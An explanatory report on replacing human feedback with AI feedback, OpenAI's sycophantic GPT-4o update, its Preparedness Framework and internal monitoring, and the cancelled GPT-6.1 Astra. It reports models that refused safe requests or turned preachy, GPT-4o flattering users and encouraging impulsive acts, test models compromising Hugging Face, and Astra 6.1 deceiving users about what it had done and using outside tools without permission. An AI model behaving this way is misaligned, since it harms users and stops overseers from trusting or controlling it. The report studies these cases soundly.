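With too much training under the new method, the model became preachy or added stock phrases, such as "valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Google's direct comparison

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at Google. They trained copies of a small model on either human preferences or preferences from a much larger model, then asked people to judge the results. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the AI-feedback version to the original model 71% of the time, and the human-feedback version 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two kinds of feedback was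 statistically significant, and people showed no clear preference when they compared the two trained versions directly.

AI feedback did better on harmlessness. Evaluators rated 88% of answers from the model trained with AI feedback harmless, compared with 76% with human feedback and 64% with neither. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier crowd workers, so the result does not show that a model would label better than people given better instructions.

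The trained models also wrote longer summaries, which can sway human judges. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates over the untreated model to 59% and 61%. AI feedback still performed about as well as human feedback, but the improvement from both was smaller than it first appeared.

Lee and colleagues also compared the models' labels with human ones. With the best instructions, the large model agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, while other researchers had found that human labellers agreed with one another on 73% to 77%. But the 78% covers only pairs on which the human labeller had been confident, which are presumably easier. Agreement was lower for helpfulness (69%) and harmlessness (72%). The order of the answers also affected the labels. When the researchers swapped the answers, the large model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest model in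 56%. The researchers therefore asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

They made exceptions for medicine, law and employment, where they said trained human experts should remain "the gold standard". In the same year, raters without medical training were judging Bard's answers about drug doses.

### OpenAI's rules

General principles leave the judging model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI's policies into statements that are easier to check, such as whether an answer contains a short apology, refuses the request or sounds judgemental. A model grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula turns these probabilities into a score:

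*total reward = score from human helpfulness preferences + sum of (weight × probability)*

The weights ensure that, for a dangerous request, a brief and polite refusal scores above a scolding one, and both score above an answer that complies. OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions, and automatically generated the examples they used to set the weights.

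For comparison, OpenAI trained another model on safety labels from people who had been doing similar work for months. Researchers then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Safety training | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules and a model grader | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

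The combined score favours the rules, but it counts a refused safe request and an unsafe answer as equally bad. A developer who thinks unsafe answers are much worse could reasonably choose the model trained on human labels. The difference in unsafe answers was larger on unsafe prompts from real users. Three automated tools found unsafe content in 4% to 5% of the rule-trained model's answers, depending on the tool, compared with 0.2% to 1.2% for the model trained on human labels.

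Human labelling had caused problems that were hard to foresee. Some annotators preferred answers that gave an American suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. The first model trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test, because the labellers' instructions had produced too few examples in which refusing was wrong. The researchers repaired the data by hand before making the comparison above. Correcting a rule for a model grader would have been much faster. But the method needs a capable grader. The largest one classified 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%. Mu and colleagues also acknowledge that replacing human safety feedback with model feedback reduces human supervision and may magnify the models' biases. They give no price per label.

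### What 100,000 comparisons cost

Only Lee and colleagues published prices. They estimated that having a model compare two summaries cost $0.06, based on GPT-4's list price in 2023 and with each pair judged in both orders. Google Cloud's labelling service would have charged about $0.67 for a person to read the same 304 words and choose the better summary. At these prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $6,000 with a model and $67,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the labellers, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the model.

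For short texts the ratio can be far greater. The study of TikTok comments reported a price of eight cents per label from people and a tenth of a cent from a model, so 100,000 labels would cost $8,000 from people and $100 from a model. Using experts widens the gap because they charge more. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour and judges ten pairs an hour would cost $4m for 100,000 pairs.

The crowd-worker costs are small for a leading AI company. At Google's prices, human labels for all of Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness comparisons would have cost about $122,000, and model labels $11,000. Saving $111,000 hardly explains a change of method, and time probably mattered more. Reading 100,000 pairs of that length at 240 words a minute takes about 2,100 hours, so forty contractors would need well over a week just to read them, and they would have to start again whenever the company changed its policy.

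The researchers are open about wanting to save money and time. But none of the three papers gives a deadline or a rival's launch as the reason, so the papers show a general commercial incentive rather than a hurried decision.

### Where models match people, and where they don't

These experiments used models that are now obsolete, and a better judge should make fewer mistakes. Newer studies find close agreement between models and people on some tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model checked 90 answers for violations of a rubric. The model agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, close to the 88.9% rate at which the people agreed with one another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue.

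Similar rates of agreement can hide errors that mostly go in one direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a model's labels with human labels on a collection of possible hate speech, and 86.4% matched. But the model labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and missed 270 hateful ones. A chat model trained on such labels might learn to refuse too much, the same problem OpenAI had found in its human labels.

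Expert tasks are harder for model judges. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of experts about which answer was better 75.3% of the time, while Claude-4-Sonnet agreed 50.0% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that one model will judge well because another did.

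Models also overrate their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, so the correct verdict was clear. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. If such a judge wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures, it would pass more than 15% of its own. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

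In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of eight models judging medical answers, all eight ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did little to help, as seven still favoured their own answers. Hiding who wrote each answer is not much protection either, because telling the judges changed the bias by only about 8%. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, so a company that uses its latest model to train the next one risks rewarding the faults they share.

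Buying more labels from a model judge doesn't remove its bias. Suppose people are evenly split between long and short answers, but the judge chooses the long one 60% of the time. A sample of 1,000 of its labels gives an estimate of 60%, plus or minus 3 points. With 100,000 labels the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the estimate is still about 10 points too high. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes model labels as "systematically—not randomly—wrong" and argues that correcting them requires an outside source of truth. Judges from different companies may not provide one, because research cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found, across more than 350 models, that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different providers.

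Many researchers therefore combine the two kinds of label. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a set of human labels to correct for the bias in model labels, and does better than simply mixing them. Another approach is to send people only the cases where they are most useful. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a project at Microsoft, did this in four steps:

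1. A general-purpose model labels every pair of answers.
2. A reward model learns from those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. Pairs on which the reward model is unsure, or disagrees with the label, are suspect. The system reverses the most contradictory labels and sends a selection of the others to people.
4. The corrected data trains a new reward model, and the process repeats.

The labels became as accurate as a fully human set with 6% to 7% of the usual human effort. At Google's prices, having a model label 100,000 pairs and people label 7,000 of them would cost about $10,700, less than a sixth of the all-human price. The risk is that the reward model would learn the first model's consistent mistakes as if they were genuine preferences, with no sign that anything was wrong. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people about a small sample of the seemingly safe pairs,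 fewer than 0.1% of the total. That check would expose a gross misunderstanding but would probably miss a rare error about medicines.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which mixture of human and model labels would produce the best reward model. The mixtures it chose produced better reward models than all-human or all-model labels did. The paper reports that human judgement helped most with prompts that were moderately complex or raised a moderate safety concern. So the cheapest system that works well still needs people to label some prompts, including some that raise safety concerns.

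Replacing human feedback with model feedback may be harder for the leading companies than for their customers. A small firm can use a judge that is better than the model it is training, but a company training the world's best model has no better model to use. *ABC-Align* cites a proof that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many model labels the company adds.

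### Reasons other than money

AI feedback spares people some unpleasant work. Sama's labellers said reading about abuse and murder had scarred them, and Anthropic's 2023 post *Claude’s Constitution* gives exposure to disturbing text as one reason to use a model instead. The benefit was only partial in the original experiment, because people had written 42,496 of the prompts while trying to provoke harmful answers, and crowd workers compared the finished models.

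Consistency is another reason to replace human feedback with model feedback. A model can apply the same instruction 100,000 times without fatigue, whereas human raters may interpret it in many different ways. The model's consistency is an advantage if the instruction is right, but if it is wrong, disagreements among human raters might have revealed the mistake.

Anthropic also argues that written principles are easier to inspect and change than a large set of private ratings. Anyone can read and object to the instruction in its 2023 list to avoid giving medical advice, but they would learn little from reading tens of thousands of choices between A and B. Still, "less harmful" in a published principle could mean many things, and an outsider would need to see the resulting labels to know how the judge applied it.

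*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier list with a long description of the character and values Anthropic wants its model to have, and this description plays "a crucial role" in training. People led the writing, but the credited authors include several Claude models, so Anthropic now uses models to help write the standard as well as to apply it.

These arguments would justify using AI feedback even if it cost as much as human labour, but not doing so without any human labels to check it against, since collecting a few thousand labels would expose few people to harm and cost little.

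### The market for expert judgement

Part of the spending on human judgement has grown enormously, which suggests that models do not judge well enough to replace people. In software, a program can test whether code works, so a model can learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in detail, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网.

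The feature draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Some write rubrics, while others check the rubrics, produce ideal answers or look for requests that the best models fail to handle. Teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out the business of an imaginary company, creating a hundred or more documents for a model to work with. A recent advertisement sought an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

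A rubric spreads the cost of expert judgement over many answers. A rubric that takes a lawyer five hours to write at $400 an hour costs $2,000. If a model grader then applies it to 10,000 answers, the lawyer's share of the cost is 20 cents an answer. The company is buying more human expertise while having people read a smaller share of what its model writes.

Mercor shows how large this trade has become. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a recruitment business, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers. The Star reports that Mercor pays contractors $4m a day, which comes to about $1.5 billion a year. One day's pay would buy about six million ordinary comparisons at Google's 2023 price. Reuters reported in 2025 that two competitors, Surge AI and Scale AI, had taken in more than $1 billion and $870m respectively in 2024. Scale now claims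 to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge advertises lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court.

Demand for less specialised work has been weaker. Business Insider reported that in September 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, dismissed about 500 generalist annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team. xAI said it would expand its specialist team tenfold. The company was changing the kind of human judgement it paid for, so the dismissals aren't evidence that it had stopped needing people.

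Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after more than two decades. Krista Pawloski, a former worker, writes in the In These Times essay *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that Amazon had been withdrawing for years while Mercor, Prolific, Outlier and others took its business. By 2022, Anthropic, which had relied mainly on Mechanical Turk and Upwork, was using Surge's workers to test Constitutional AI. Models probably took over some of the simple tasks, but Pawloski doesn't estimate how many.

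Experts, like some of OpenAI's contractors, may hand their work to a model. A retail specialist told 凤凰网 that she had asked chatbots to help her write questions they would get wrong, after her time for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half.

### Capability or safety

The traceable money seems to go more to capability than to safety. The professions in demand are ones whose work AI companies hope to sell. In the early experiments, both Anthropic and OpenAI kept human preferences for helpfulness and automated the judging of harm. Even in OpenAI's human-labelled comparison, human safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data.

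Some of this has an innocent explanation. It is easier to write a rule for refusing to help with a burglary than for drafting a good merger agreement, so it makes sense to automate the simpler judgement first. Companies have also removed people from capability training wherever a program can check the work, as it can for much of software. The two kinds of spending also overlap. A doctor who writes a rubric for medical answers makes the product more valuable and its advice safer, and OpenAI's Project Lily reviewers mark down flattery as well as unhelpful answers.

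In OpenAI's own experiment, the more expensive human labels led to a lower rate of unsafe answers than the rules did, but also to many more refusals. The companies do not publish how much they spend on human safety judgements, or how often they compare a model's safety labels with an expert's. The boom in expert labelling is good evidence that AI companies will pay for human judgement when it improves their products, but without those figures it is weak evidence that they will pay for it when it only prevents harm.

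## The GPT-4o update that testers doubted and OpenAI released

In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT even though some of its expert testers had said that the new version felt wrong. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and does not mention the testers. In the second, published on 2 May, OpenAI describes the testers' doubts and admits that launching was "the wrong call". In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave more detail about the internal debate in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with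 more than 40 current and former employees.

### How approval became a reward

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

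The clicks are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also like being agreed with. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training scores an honest answer and a flattering one. In this invented example, the primary signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer's lead is

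(1 − *w*) × (0.8 − 0.5) + *w* × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.3 − 0.7*w*

With no weight on approval, the honest answer scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one. At a weight of 30% the gap shrinks to 0.09, and above 43% the flattering answer scores higher. If the changes to memory and data each raise the flattering answer's relative score by another 0.05, any one of the three changes alone would still leave the honest answer ahead, but all three together, with approval weighted at 30%, would put it behind by 0.01. Even a small gap can change how a model behaves if it recurs across many conversations in training.

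OpenAI gives no weights in either account. Staff who examined the update afterwards similarly told the Times that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

### What the tests could detect

Engineers built many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

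OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no automated test in the launch process measured it. The quality tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a model would help malicious users, rather than whether its flattery would harm sincere ones. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the launch checks.

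A basic test for sycophancy need not have cost much. A tester could show the model the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The A/B test could not distinguish a more useful model from a more flattering one, because it measured the same kind of approval that the training had just rewarded. It was also poorly suited to finding rare harm. After a later model came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to affect an average. OpenAI would not have noticed them after a launch either, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological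 distress.

The remaining check came from people on the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They tried each new version in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The sources differ on how specific the warning was. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the formal review recorded only the vaguer complaint. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the fault before the launch, and releasing the update anyway was a more serious failure than missing the fault would have been.

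### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. Neither account says who made the decision, although the Times reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. The alternative was to wait while the testers worked out what was bothering them. OpenAI already employed these people, so waiting would mainly have taken time, but the company does not say how much time or what a delay would have cost.

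Even a vague objection can be better evidence than a clear test result. Suppose OpenAI had thought HH equally likely to be a real improvement or just more flattering. If 90% of versions of either kind would do well in an A/B test, a good result doesn't change the 50% chance that HH is just more flattering. If testers complain about 60% of flattering versions and only 10% of real improvements, their complaint raises that chance to 86%. If they instead complain about 50% of real improvements, it raises the chance only to 55%.

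These numbers are also invented. The real ones would matter a great deal, but OpenAI does not say how often its testers had disliked updates that turned out well. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, is somewhat sympathetic to the company because odd models are common, their faults are hard to identify, and OpenAI had something like hundreds of other signals to check. A manager who stopped a launch for every hunch might release very little. However, none of the good scores measured the quality the testers were complaining about, so they did not contradict the testers.

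OpenAI had therefore paid testers for their judgement and considered it, but gave more weight to measured user preference. Hiring more testers would have made little difference unless their objections counted for more. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory predicts that a quality that is hard to measure will be neglected in favour of one that is easy to measure, but in this case testers had also told OpenAI about the quality it wasn't measuring.

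### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It had expected the change to be subtle and says it did not proactively announce it, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Friday that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Over the weekend users shared examples of the new behaviour. Fortune describes one in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

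The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT annoyingly sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The decision to keep GG received less attention, but it probably mattered more to users, since hundreds of millions of people were using GG again.

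It also complicates any estimate of the harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can hardly have caused most of these crises. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself that April, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. These cases are better evidence about the whole series of updates than about the decision to launch HH.

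### Engagement as a motive

Turley had come to OpenAI to develop products that made money. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley said this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

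That is probably right for most users, but OpenAI had reason to be careful with the measure. In a study it began with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 2024, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. Either way, frequent visits are not a reliable sign that a person is benefiting.

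There is good evidence that OpenAI tracked return visits, that HH did well on that measure, and that the company gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts. The claim that OpenAI launched HH to increase usage or revenue is an inference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote nobody who gives that reason, and the people in charge may have believed that a version users preferred was a better product.

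The clearest evidence of commercial pressure dates from October 2025, six months after the launch. Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that its newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is good evidence of the conditions in which OpenAI had to keep its May promises, but it cannot explain the April launch.

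### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

The most important of those promises was to treat faults such as hallucination, deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI committed to doing this based on testers' impressions, even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

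OpenAI seems to have changed its approach to sycophancy in later models. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. By 2026 OpenAI was paying Project Lily's reviewers to mark down flattery, and that September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests.

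The shelved launch is evidence that bad behaviour can now stop a release, but in that case the tests had gone badly. To address the mistake of April 2025, OpenAI promised to stop a launch even when test results are good if the testers are uneasy. Outsiders can check that promise only if OpenAI discloses such a case. At least one lesser fault seems to have reached the public, because TechRadar describes OpenAI cutting back "teaser-style phrasing" that ChatGPT was already using.

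User preferences also remained a strong influence on OpenAI. Many people hated losing GPT-4o, and one angry Reddit post received 10,000 upvotes. Altman soon agreed to bring the model back, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts. OpenAI later said it had taken some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2026), and it let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This did not break the promise, since a chatbot can be warm without being dishonest, but it made the testers' job harder because they had to tell warmth from dishonesty.

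In a message to staff, Altman also called for "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing The Wall Street Journal, takes this to mean more engagement, even if that means more sycophancy. The phrase could equally describe OpenAI's promise, in its first account, to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate approval. The right reading depends on which signals are used and how they are weighted, and neither is public.

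Lawsuits may eventually reveal more about the decision. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, presenting sycophancy as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states are making the same inference about motive, but they have to prove it.

The private cases have so far produced procedural rulings. A federal judge decided only that a lawsuit involving GPT-4o could continue alongside a related state court case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In August 2026 a San Francisco judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the coordinated California cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

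In June 2026, New York's attorney general, acting for 42 states, subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). If those records cover April 2025, they could show who approved HH and what the testers had told them.

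## OpenAI's release decisions: days of testing in 2025, a cancelled launch in 2026

On 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its sycophantic update, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time it gave people to test new models for safety, based on interviews with eight people familiar with the tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some of those working on o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had only days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

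The newspaper also described a concern that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical and that automation had made its testing more efficient. It had faced a similar complaint in 2024, when The Washington Post reported that safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its May launch. OpenAI said then that it had not cut corners.

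How much a short test misses depends on whether anyone knows what to look for. Suppose testers find a certain fault at random, after 60 days on average. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which is 95% for six months and 11% for one week. If automation makes the search 25 times as fast, one week is nearly as good as six months without it. But automation can speed up only the tests that somebody has already thought of, and those are unlikely to include a test for a capability that surprises people after two months.

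The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair to OpenAI. GPT-4's testers presumably spent part of their six months designing tests that o3's testers could reuse, and the whole process for o3 may have lasted longer than the time some testers had. The reports are good evidence that people felt rushed, but weaker evidence that OpenAI missed anything.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires

Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets no minimum time for testing. It covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each. In outline, they are:

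| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

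A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, and until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development". Flattery is not on the list, and in the same revision OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of the framework. These rules therefore did not cover the GPT-4o update of 24 April.

A new frontier model goes through the following steps:

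1. OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has a score, fixed in advance, at which the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, receives a report on the results.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert red teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.
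4. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision.

Expert testing is optional under this system. If the automated scores stay below the chosen levels, the group may conclude that the model is safe enough and recommend nothing further. This saves experts' time for doubtful cases, but relies on the automated tests to identify those cases. OpenAI recognises part of this problem, since it treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do.

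The group has little power of its own. The company's leadership appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster" and asks it to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that hard-to-measure work is better given to people whose rewards do not depend on easily measured work. At OpenAI, the person who chooses the reviewers is also responsible for revenue and launch dates, although the board can reverse leadership's decisions. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, which makes it harder to overrule the group quietly.

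### When a rival goes first

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival releases a High or Critical model with weaker ones. OpenAI must make the change public, the change must not add meaningful risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's.

The argument for this clause is that safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has released a similarly dangerous model. Suppose the first poorly protected model on the market would raise the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack from 1% to 10%. A second might raise it only from 10% to 10.5%. Strict safeguards on the second model would then prevent few attacks and might turn away customers who need help with defence.

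But if five companies in turn reason this way, and each adds half a percentage point, the chance rises to 12.5%. Each can say its own contribution was not meaningful. Because the clause requires OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival, two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But if a rival had no rules at all, OpenAI could keep lowering its own safeguards in response, as long as it stayed slightly stricter. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, though it could not use the clause in secret without breaking its own rule.

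### The pause of August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the incident, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns.

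On 18 August, OpenAI described its response to the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the incident, it stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs and looked for more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Many other projects were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either.

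It is debatable whether this satisfied the framework. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was still promising that update. Some Astra training was continuing under the new security rules, although the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified Critical-level safeguards. The company could reply that it had by then defined stricter requirements and had not yet confirmed Astra's rating. But anyone who relied on the 2025 version would have expected the standards to be ready before the model.

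### A fifth more computing power

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored only some of its internal work, mainly the runs it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, a smaller model than Astra, uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

In the first layer, programs inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

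OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, meaning the computing power used to run the models. It must add a smaller percentage to OpenAI's whole computing bill, which also includes work that the system does not monitor.

This oversight is expensive, but most of it is automated, because people could hardly read all the output. If the monitored models produced a billion words a day, about 8,700 people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up. OpenAI chose the more expensive option, since the realistic alternative to automated monitoring was to keep leaving some of the work unmonitored.

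People make the final decision, and the rule requires them to stop if they are unsure. OpenAI had no such rule in April 2025, when some testers felt that something was off with the GPT-4o update, and it went ahead with the launch. But under the new default, every unresolved alert interrupts research, which gives OpenAI a reason to make the detectors less sensitive. Outsiders could judge whether it had done so if they knew how often the system misses real trouble and raises false alarms, but the August statement gives neither rate.

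Even with the pause, OpenAI tested the model for less than six months. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing on 7 August that it might be at the Critical level. Some testing had taken place before the announcement, so the whole process lasted longer than 27 days. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and described stronger protection against harmful cyber actions. The company initially reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a group of testers.

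### The cancelled launch

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed later in September, and GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described the releases as coming at "breakneck speed". A company that launches a major model every month and tests each one for six months would have six in testing at any time, each more advanced than the last. A return to GPT-4's schedule is therefore hard to imagine unless releases slow down a great deal.

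On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to Zeff's Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The model wrote better than its predecessors and was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it would continue without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

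Suppose a user asks such a model to check a folder of invoices. The model might upload them to an outside accounting service without asking, check half of them, and report that it had checked them all. The unauthorized upload and the false report make each other more serious, because the user cannot undo an action they never learn about. Both faults matter more in a model that can work for a long time by itself.

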